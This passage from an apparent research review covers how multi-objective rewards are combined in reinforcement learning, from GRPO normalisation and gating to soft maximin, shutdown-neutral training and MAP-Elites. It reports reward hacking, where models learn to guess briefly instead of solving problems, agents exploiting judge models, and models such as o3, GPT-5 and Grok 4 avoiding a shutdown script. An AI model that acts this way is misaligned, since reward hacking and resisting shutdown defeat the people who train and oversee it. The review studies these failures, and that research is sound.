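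Other papers have used the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trained a search agent with it. But the advantage may not be general. When Leng and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on 15 benchmarks, GDPO's average was 0.4 points lower for one model, 0.5 higher for another and 1.4 lower for a third.

### A hard reward and an easy one

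Normalising each reward separately gives them equal influence. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that equal influence is dangerous when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They distinguish a primary reward, such as correctness, from an auxiliary one, such as brevity.

Their mathematical model has one prompt and three possible actions. One action earns nothing. The auxiliary action, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the auxiliary reward. The primary action, such as working through the problem, aims at the primary reward. Two numbers describe the situation:

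- The compatibility, η, is the probability that an action earns both rewards. It is the same for the auxiliary and primary actions.
- The primary success rate, ρ, is the probability that the primary action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

In the paper's main example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9.

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
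| Primary reward only | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Auxiliary reward only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The auxiliary action therefore earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 and the auxiliary reward every time. The primary action earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91 and the auxiliary reward with probability 0.1. If the designers' true reward gives the primary reward a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1, the two actions are worth

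auxiliary: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19,

primary: 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.829.

The primary action is more than four times as good. But if training adds the two rewards, the auxiliary action earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 on average, which is 0.09 more than the primary action's 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01.

Li and colleagues prove that this happens with any rule that treats the two rewards alike, provided that it gives more for one success than for none and at least as much for two as for one. The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the other 90% of cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action fails one time in ten. Because the rule gives the same amount for either reward, the auxiliary action gets a higher combined reward on average.

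Under GRPO, this small lead is enough to push the probability of choosing the auxiliary action towards 100% from any starting point, as long as η and ρ are both below 1. An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage whatever mix of actions the policy currently uses. In a simulation that began with the auxiliary action at 5% and the primary action at 45%, training at first favoured the primary action, and the true reward rose. The true reward then fell towards 0.19 as the policy shifted to the auxiliary action.

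The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which can give different advantages to two answers with the same total. In the same simulation, MO-GRPO also ended at the auxiliary action, and got there faster than GRPO. When Li and colleagues raised the compatibility to 0.2, MO-GRPO kept the primary action.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

An obvious objection is that the designers chose the wrong weights. They valued the two rewards at 0.9 and 0.1 but trained on an equal sum, and the algorithm maximised that sum. The simulations partly support this objection. In the main example, training selects the primary action once the primary weight is about 1.1 times the auxiliary weight.

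But the primary action in that example succeeds nine times in ten, and many training problems are much harder. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, none of them correct and two of them short. GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of 1.62 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1, because the standard deviation it divides by shrinks in proportion to the reward. On problems the model never solves, any positive weight on brevity therefore has the same effect.

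In simulations with a primary success rate of 0.2, where no answer could earn both rewards, training selected the auxiliary action even when the auxiliary reward's weight was a thousandth of the primary reward's. A training set usually contains both easy and hard problems, so one weight may not be safe for all of them.

Developers could preserve the difference in weights by not dividing by the standard deviation. But when Liu and colleagues tried this in their tool-use test, the model never learned the required format.

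### Experiments on language models

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters. In mathematics, the primary reward was for correct answers. The auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens in one setting and for negative final answers in the other. The second setting imitated a faulty grader, since only about 5% of correct answers were negative.

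The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on problems it hadn't trained on. Pass@4 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Pass@4, with brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Pass@4, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
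| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When the equal sum included a reward for brevity, the model learned to skip the working and guess. In a similar run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21. The model answered "1" in eight tokens, but the correct answer is 4. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored lower than the guessing model, probably because the researchers cut answers off at 512 tokens and its answers averaged 497.

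The weighted sum worked for Qwen3-4B when the flawed reward was for negative answers, but with the same weights, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers became negative. A method that trains on a constraint also failed in both settings, as did a rule that gave credit only when an answer earned both rewards.

Two Llama models gave similar results with the negative-answer reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, pass@4 was 0.926 after training on correctness alone, 0.075 with the equal sum and 0.936 with Li and colleagues' method. In programming, Li and colleagues added a reward for code that ran in less than 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350 with the equal sum, while with their method it was 0.595.

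The brevity results for Llama were less dramatic. Training on correctness alone gave both models a single-attempt accuracy of 0.766. Li and colleagues' method reached 0.657 and 0.627, but a constraint also kept accuracy above 0.6, and some rules that treated the rewards alike kept it between 0.55 and 0.62.

The collapse also depends on how strict the auxiliary reward is. A limit of 200 tokens is well below the 310 that Qwen3-4B used when trained only on correctness. When Liu and colleagues added a length reward with a 4,000-token limit to a correctness reward, GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy only from 55.4% to 50.2%. The theorem describes the average update in a three-action model trained indefinitely. In some of its cases the takeover needs a million updates, while real runs often last a few hundred steps. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the pressure,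 but experiments are needed to show whether it matters before training stops.

### Rewarding the rest only when the main objective is met

Li and colleagues call their method trust-anchored gating. It chooses one reward as an anchor and gives no credit for the others unless an answer earns the anchor. With one auxiliary reward, the combined reward is

*R* = *R*<sub>P</sub> × (1 + λ*R*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 + λ),

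where *R*<sub>P</sub> is the anchor, *R*<sub>A</sub> is the auxiliary reward and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, a correct and short answer earns 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0.

In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary action now earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average. The primary action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that training then always ends at the primary action for any positive λ, provided the primary action sometimes succeeds.

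The gain over the equal sum was large, from 0.220 to 0.581 for Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward. Answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, though pass@4 was about 5 percentage points lower. Because the learner still receives one number for each answer, the result is evidence against careless ways of merging rewards, not against scalar rewards in general.

Other developers use similar gates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends one for search agents, after simply adding the rewards together let agents raise their secondary scores while sacrificing correctness. Its main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the right one. The secondary rewards, such as those for citing evidence and avoiding redundant searches, are multiplied by F1 × sigmoid(F1). This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

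Liu and colleagues first lowered the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, which had little effect. They then gave their 7-billion-parameter model a length reward only when its answer was correct. With GDPO, its AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to safety. It found that language models with a search tool produced harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without one, and up to three times as often after training to answer questions correctly. A model's search may have a harmless purpose, but its answer can still repeat dangerous details from the pages it finds.

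One objective for harmful requests is *S* × *H*, where *S* is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and *H* is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. Suppose a request asks how to secretly track someone, and a judge scores detailed instructions *S* = 0 and *H* = 4, and a bare refusal *S* = 1 and *H* = 1. Adding the scores would rank the instructions higher, by 4 to 2, while multiplying them ranks the refusal higher, by 1 to 0. A safe answer that explains the law and suggests legal alternatives could score 4 under multiplication.

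The product *S* × *H*/4 is Li and colleagues' gate with safety as the anchor. If *h* = (*H* − 1)/3 rescales helpfulness to run from 0 to 1, the product equals *S* × (1 + 3*h*)/4, which is their formula with λ = 3. Because *H* never falls below 1, a safe answer always earns some reward. If the lowest helpfulness score were 0, a safe but useless answer would earn no more than a dangerous one.

Zhan and colleagues gave unsafe answers a negative score and added a separate reward for safe search queries. They trained the agent on a mix of harmful requests and ordinary questions, and rewarded correct answers to the ordinary ones. This training cut the rate of harmful answers by more than 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model, which did about as well on ordinary questions as a model trained only for correctness. But another language model judged what was safe, so the agent could still learn to exploit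 that judge's mistakes.

### Limits of gating

A gate stops wrong answers from earning auxiliary rewards, but it doesn't control how correct answers are scored against each other. Leng and colleagues give the example of eight correct answers, one of which scores 0.01 less than the others for brevity. Because only brevity separates them, normalisation magnifies this tiny difference and gives the longer answer a score of −2.47. In another group, four answers earn both rewards and four wrong answers earn neither. Each wrong answer gets −1.87, a smaller penalty than the correct answer in the first group received for being slightly longer.

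This effect is large enough to matter. All the auxiliary rewards in Leng and colleagues' experiments were gated, yet removing them raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 7.9 points compared with GDPO. Removing them also lowered its writing score by 5.3 points, so the auxiliary rewards helped with some tasks. Their method, CONCUR, never lets an auxiliary reward reverse the order set by the main reward, and by default it ignores differences among answers with full marks on the main reward. It improved on GDPO by 7.4 points in mathematics and 6.3 in writing.

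Gating also depends on choosing the right anchor. When designers don't know which reward to trust, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model least. They reason that shortcuts, such as giving the same negative number every time, are things the original model almost never did, so learning them changes the model more. They measure the change by calculating how much more probable the trained copy's text is under the copy than under the original model. On the Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards changed the model between 2.8 and 23 times as much as correctness did, so the method chose correctness every time.

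However, this test favours whatever the model already tends to do, which may not be what matters most. A reward for polite wording would probably change a polite model very little and could be chosen ahead of correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can cause little change and still not match what the designers want. They also assume that at least one reward has no shortcut, which is plausible in their experiments because they used exact answers and program tests. If a model can fool the check on the anchor, the gate opens for wrong answers too. In writing, where the anchor is a judge model's opinion, Leng and colleagues found smaller gains when a second judge scored the results.

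Some systems have no single main objective. A medical assistant, for example, has to be accurate, honest and safe. Li and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Designers could gate the rewards in sequence, so that accuracy counts only if an answer is safe, and brevity only if it is also accurate. But they would then have to decide how safe an answer must be, and a strict order can be wrong when a slight loss on one objective would bring a large gain on another.

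## Whether several objectives restrain extreme behaviour

The rule that combines objectives also determines how far an agent will pursue any one of them. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that an agent with many objectives is safer because each objective limits how far it will pursue the others. An agent that only maximised human happiness might keep people in a comfortable prison, but one that also valued their autonomy would count the prison as a loss.

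Adding a second objective doesn't by itself restrain extreme behaviour, because in a plain sum a big enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another. The restraint has to come from a different way of combining the objectives, though designers could build most of the rules below into a scalar reward.

### One factory under six rules

Suppose an agent runs a factory beside a river and can choose among five production rates. The last four columns show each rate's score under four different rules.

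| Rate | Goods | Damage | Plain sum | Goods capped at 9 | Diminishing returns | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.89 | **0.74** |
| Steady | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **0.95** | 0.23 |
| Brisk | 10 | 2 | 8 | **7** | 0.40 | −3.99 |
| Flat out | 20 | 6 | **14** | 3 | −2.96 | −399 |

The plain sum is goods minus damage, and it is highest when the agent runs flat out. With the cap, goods beyond a threshold add nothing, so the agent has no reason to accept the extra damage of going from brisk to flat out. Under diminishing returns, *G* goods are worth ln(1 + *G*), so each further item adds less than the one before.

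Soft maximin also makes losses hurt more as they grow. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, apply the following function to each objective and add the results:

*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive, and 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup> otherwise.

Damage of 2 counts as *x* = −2, which gives −6.39. Strict maximin, which maximises whichever objective scores worse, would leave the factory idle, because running it at any rate does some damage.

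Under a priority ordering with a threshold, the agent first keeps damage within a limit, then makes as many goods as possible. It chooses the brisk rate if the limit is 2 and the steady rate if the limit is 1. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives training algorithms for strict priority orderings and proves that these algorithms converge to the right policies.

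These rules differ in how strictly they limit damage. With the priority ordering and a damage limit of 2, an agent would refuse to make a million goods if doing so caused damage of 2.1. With diminishing returns, it would accept damage of 6 for a little over 1,000 goods. With soft maximin, it would need about 10<sup>175</sup> goods to accept the same damage.

All of this depends on measuring the damage. If the pollution gauge broke and always showed 0, the plain sum, diminishing returns, soft maximin and the priority ordering would all favour running flat out. The capped agent would score brisk and flat out equally. Only a target that penalised making too much, such as a score that fell with every item above or below 9, would still limit production. Limiting the reward for goods gives some protection against harms that nobody measures, which a penalty on known damage can't do. But with a cap,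 an agent that isn't certain it has made 9 goods can still raise its expected score by making more.

### Low-impact agents

Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) instead gave agents a second reward that a program calculated from changes in the environment. The agents combined it with the reward for their main task using priority orderings. A separate performance score, which the agents never received, measured what the designers wanted.

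Smith and his co-authors later used four of these small simulated worlds to compare rules. In one, the agent had to get past a box. Pushing it into a corner was quick but irreversible, while pushing it aside took longer. In another, the agent could save time by leaving doors open. In the other two, it carried bottles that it might drop, and in one of those, dropped bottles broke. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table shows the average performance score after training.

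| World | Plain sum | Priority with threshold | Soft maximin | Plain sum, impact penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The priority ordering prevented the side effects in all four worlds, but the last column shows that a plain sum did just as well once the impact penalty was large enough. The ordering's main advantage was that its scores didn't depend on the size of the main reward. When the researchers made that reward 100 times larger, the ordering got the same scores, while the plain sum got −4 with the box and 16.3 with the breakable bottles.

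The ordering did depend on its threshold. When the researchers made the impact penalty 100 times smaller without changing the threshold, the ordering's scores fell to −4 with the box, 25 with the doors and 17.3 with the breakable bottles. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem. Designers still have to put the objectives on suitable scales, even when a rule curves or cuts off the scores.

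Thresholds also made learning harder. While exploring, an agent carrying two breakable bottles could stop doing anything useful because every way of finishing the task seemed to risk too much damage. Soft maximin always gave some weight to the main task, and averaged 6.5 during training in that world, against 1.8 for the priority ordering. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues reported a related difficulty with noisy estimates. In the factory, an error that raised the predicted damage from 1.9 to 2.1 could rule out the best option.

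Smith and colleagues also tested whether their rule, soft maximin, would balance needs over time. An agent lost water while it collected food, lost food while it collected water, and lost a little of both when it moved between them. The agent alternated between food and water under soft maximin, but under a plain sum it settled on one and neglected the other.

They then added gold, which the agent could accumulate without limit. When the reward for visiting the gold was 16 times the basic amount, the soft maximin agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps there. An agent with an older rule, under which the benefit of any gain levels off completely, spent 40. Smith and colleagues regard the soft maximin agent's more frequent visits as an advantage, since an agent that ignores large gains isn't much use. But this also means a large enough reward can still draw their agent away from its other objectives.

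### Restraint in every episode

An agent can stay within a limit on average while doing serious harm in a few episodes. Singh and colleagues tested whether judging each episode separately prevents this. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. An agent trained only on the game's score earned 37.1 points on average and killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes.

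The per-episode method used a soft priority ordering with a budget of one killing. The agent received its game score minus 1 point per killing, but it lost nearly all credit for the score if it killed more than once. An episode with 35 game points was worth about 34 with one killing and about −2 with two. The researchers compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum and one trained with an adjustable multiplier that limited the average number of killings.

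| Method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the weighted-sum agent because that agent had a higher score. With a larger weight on killings, it scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 killings in its worst episodes. All the methods offered much the same trade-off between average score and average killings, so someone who looked only at averages would have seen no benefit from the per-episode budget.

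The per-episode budget and the limit on the average differed more in a second task, where each unit of wood an agent cut beyond eight in an episode counted as a violation. At similar scores, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the limit on the average. However, one of the three training runs in this task collapsed.

These results are good evidence that, when a program detects nearly every violation, the shape of an objective can prevent rare bad episodes with little downside. To measure the benefit of the budget itself, the researchers gave a weighted-sum agent the same running totals as the per-episode agent. It behaved like the other weighted-sum agents, so the extra information didn't explain the result.

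### Language models that stopped balancing

A model can fail to follow even a well-shaped reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple 100-step balancing tasks. At each step, the model chose how much of one or two resources to consume, then received the new quantities and its rewards as text. Each model attempted each task ten times.

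Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target. When given two, they often began well but then started to maximise one, although the reward fell when either quantity exceeded its target. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at nearly every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target.

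In another task, both resources had diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to divide consumption between them. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had consumed 149 of the first resource and 151 of the second by step 7. It soon switched entirely to the first and finished with 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the two improved the results considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may be biased towards maximising a single quantity without limit, perhaps because developers add rewards together in training. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a model continues the pattern of its own recent actions. This fits the steady increases of 5 units well, and would mean the failure had less to do with the model's goals. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta later reported in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models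 neglected the other target only sometimes, and balanced both until the end in some attempts.

Neither account gives an overall failure rate, and both models are now old. The experiments show that telling a model about several bounded objectives doesn't guarantee that it will keep balancing them. They are weak evidence about the effects of training on such objectives, because the models received their rewards only as text and learned nothing permanent from them.

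### Agents whose parts must agree

The rules so far all produce an agent that can compare any two options. In his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), AI safety researcher John Wentworth considered a different kind of agent, one that behaves like a committee. Each member has its own objective, and the agent changes course only if no member objects.

Suppose one party on the factory's committee cares only about goods and another only about the river. The river party vetoes any move from the steady rate to the brisk rate, and the goods party vetoes any move back. The committee has no preference between the two rates and stays at whichever rate it started at. Smith and colleagues mention such committees as a model of preferences that depend on the path taken.

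These vetoes leave the two rates unranked, which is different from finding them equally good. If the rates were equally good, a small improvement to the steady rate, such as making 6.5 goods instead of 6, would make it better than the brisk rate. But the river's party would still veto a move from the improved steady rate to the brisk one, and the goods party would still veto the reverse. Such preferences, which philosophers call incomplete, violate the completeness axiom behind scalar rewards.

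If each objective can block a change, an agent tends to stay in its current position, which restrains it if that position is safe. A factory that started at full output would stay there, because the objective of producing goods would block every reduction. This arrangement also protects only the interests that one of the objectives covers.

### Using a gap to allow shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if people shut it down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it, so the agent expects 6 points. If it can reduce that chance to 10%, it expects 9.2. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what follows if the button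 stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

Some models already keep working when they should allow a shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models that asking for the next mathematics problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, DeepMind researchers found that explaining exactly how to comply stopped the behaviour in three leading models, so confusion may have caused some of it.

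Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between episodes of the same length. It would rather collect four coins than three before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, however many coins it could collect in the extra twelve hours. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown.

Thornley and his colleagues developed a training reward for this, called DReST, which pays less when the agent repeats its choice of episode length. A simplified version works as follows:

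1. The agent plays the same level several times. It can make the episode longer by pressing a button, and it can't remember its earlier attempts.
2. Its score for each attempt is the number of coins it collects divided by the most it could have collected in an episode of that length.
3. The program multiplies the score by 0.9 for each earlier attempt in the series that had the same length.

Over four attempts with perfect play, an agent that always chooses the long episode earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. An agent that chooses long or short at random with equal probability earns 3.71 on average. This is the best it can do, because it doesn't know what it chose before and so can't alternate deliberately. The reward divides the coins collected by the number possible, so a long episode with a hundred coins earns no more than a short one with a single coin.

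The researchers measure two things. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the episode. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses among lengths:

neutrality = −Σ *p*<sub>*l*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*l*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*l*</sub> is the probability of an episode of length *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents in small grid worlds and got close to the maximum on both measures.

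Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much performance for safety. Suppose a short episode has time for one coin and a long one has time for 100. An ordinary agent learns to collect 100, while the neutral agent averages 50.5 and still gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss can be arbitrarily large, but it arises only when the agent influences how long it runs. If people set the length of the episode, the agent can still collect as many coins as possible in the time it has.

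Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this drawback, since an agent that cares what people want could treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful. That would be a better solution if designers could rely on the agent to care, but Thornley's method is meant for agents whose other goals may have gone wrong.

### Whether the gaps would last

A more basic objection, which Wentworth himself later made with David Lorell, is that an agent with incomplete preferences may turn itself into a single maximiser. Committee members can often do better by making a deal before they know which situation they will face.

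Suppose the factory is equally likely to open in one of two places. In the first, it could make 4 more goods by doing 1 more unit of damage, and the river's party would veto the change. In the second, it could prevent 2 units of damage by making 3 fewer goods, and the goods party would veto that. If they agree in advance to make whichever change applies where the factory opens, on average it makes 0.5 more goods and does 0.5 units less damage, so both parties gain.

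But a committee that makes this bargain acts as if a unit of damage outweighed between 1.5 and 4 goods. If more bargains narrowed that figure to 2, the committee would rank the five original rates by goods minus twice the damage. Running at the maximum rate would score 20 − 12 = 8, more than any other rate, so the restraint would be gone. Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry, that an agent with conflicting values might modify or remove some of them to increase its overall reward.

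Thornley replies that an agent can avoid being exploited without completing its preferences. The usual argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them could swap the improved steady rate for the brisk rate, then the brisk rate for the original steady rate, and end up worse off than it began. The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap and still have no preference between steady and brisk.

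This answers the argument about exploitation but not the one about bargains, because a committee that refuses the factory deal misses a gain that both parties want. Thornley's agents are in a better position than the committee, since DReST scores each episode only against others of the same length. A bargain that made shutdown less likely on some days and more likely on others wouldn't improve that score, so training doesn't reward the agent for making one. It is still unknown whether a more capable agent would keep such preferences when it can plan far ahead or change its own goals, and experiments with agents that collect coins in small grids can't show this.

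## Training populations of different policies

A rule for combining objectives, however good, produces only one policy. That policy may be useless if a robot's leg breaks or an opponent finds a weakness in the policy. Another approach is to train and keep many policies that behave differently, so that the system can switch to another when one fails.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search collects different behaviours but does little to refine them. Quality-diversity search tries to do both, by keeping the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites:

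1. The designers choose a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features that describe behaviour. They divide each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
2. The program tests some random solutions and puts each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there and changes the copy slightly.
4. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its behaviour.
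5. If that cell is empty or its holder performs worse, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy and returns to step 3.

Suppose the solutions are gaits for a two-legged robot, and the designers describe each gait by how long each foot is on the ground. After a few random tests, the archive holds three gaits:

| | Right foot down less than half the time | Right foot down at least half the time |
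|---|---|---|
| Left foot down less than half the time | 0.30 m/s | empty |
| Left foot down at least half the time | 0.12 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The program picks the 0.25 m/s gait and alters a copy. The new gait keeps the left foot down 60% of the time and the right foot 40%, and moves at 0.15 m/s. It belongs in the bottom-left cell, where it replaces the 0.12 m/s gait. The 0.25 m/s gait stays in its own cell.

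The new gait is a limp, half as fast as the best gait in the archive. A search for speed alone would have discarded it. A multi-objective search would also have discarded it, because the designers don't want to maximize leaning on the left foot. That leaves speed as the only objective, so the Pareto front contains only the 0.30 m/s gait.

Mouret and Clune found that keeping slower solutions can improve the best solution found. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both sides. MAP-Elites sorted the networks in its archive by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. Over 20 runs with equal numbers of tests, its best network was more accurate than the best from an ordinary evolutionary search for accuracy.

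Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestors of four networks in the archive and found that the lines of descent often passed through many distant cells. This fits Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones. But earlier work had already shown that this problem was deceptive, and Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary.

### Robots that recover from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries that nobody had planned for. Each gait had 36 adjustable settings. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into an archive by the share of time that each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells. After 40 million tests in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer, the archive held around 13,000 gaits.

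When the real robot senses that it has slowed down, it tries gaits from the archive and corrects the archive's predicted speeds after each trial. Suppose the first gait is predicted to reach 0.32 m/s but reaches only 0.05 m/s, a shortfall of 0.27 m/s. The program then lowers its predictions for similar gaits. If a second gait has a correlation of two thirds with the first, its predicted speed falls by 0.18 m/s, from 0.30 to 0.12 m/s. A very different gait, which hardly uses the broken leg, keeps its predicted speed of 0.24 m/s, so the robot tries it next. The robot reaches 0.22 m/s and stops searching, because this is more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

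The table compares the median speed after this search with the speed of a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After searching the archive (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

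The robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to adapt to a damaged or missing leg. The results were similar when the researchers chose the six features for describing walking at random from a list of 63, so the method didn't depend on choosing them carefully.

The standard gait is a weak comparison because it couldn't adapt at all. A better comparison is a conventional search over the 36 settings without an archive, which found no working gait. Cully and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that a stock of varied behaviours can make a robot more adaptable, though the robot needs a reasonably accurate simulator beforehand and an archive that happens to contain a gait suited to the injury.

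### Removing the cells

Grids become impractical when designers care about many features. Dividing each of seven features into ten intervals gives ten million cells. If designers fix the number of cells instead, each cell becomes so large that small changes to a solution rarely move it into a different cell.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace the cells with a smooth score. They picture each solution as a lamp that lights up the behaviours around it, with better solutions shining more brightly. The aim is to light as much of the space as possible. Their algorithm maximises an approximation of the total light:

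Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> √(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>*j*</sub>) × exp(−*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>² / γ²),

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the quality of solution *i*, *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the distance between the behaviours of two solutions, and γ sets how far apart they need to be. If two solutions have qualities of 9 and 4 and behave identically, the score is 13 − 6 = 7. At a distance of γ it is 13 − 2.2 = 10.8, and at a distance of 2γ it is 12.9. The penalty is small for poor solutions, so they tend to improve first and spread out later.

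Because the score changes smoothly, gradient descent can improve the whole population, provided that quality and behaviour also change smoothly with each solution's settings. The method was competitive with the leading alternatives and worked better with many features. However, the tests used a mathematical function and image generation, so they don't show that the method makes agents more adaptable.

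Another way to avoid dividing the archive into cells is to compare each new candidate with its nearest neighbours. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies this to a language model that writes reasons for choosing, say, a company to acquire. A recommendation enters the archive if a second model judges it novel or if it beats the most similar entry.

### Leagues of opponents

In a competitive game, other policies also serve as an agent's training opponents. AlphaZero played only itself, which works well when a stronger player beats all weaker ones. But in the strategy game StarCraft II, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies indefinitely and forget how to beat earlier ones.

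Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by training a league of agents. Their system, AlphaStar, had three kinds:

- Main agents played against themselves and against every past member of the league, meeting the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
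- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. From time to time, the researchers reset the exploiters to a policy that imitated human players, which encouraged the exploiters to find new strategies. After 44 days, the 12 agents had produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

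The researchers used a simpler setting, with one map and one pairing of the game's three races, to measure what the exploiters contributed. They used Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Resistance of the league to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
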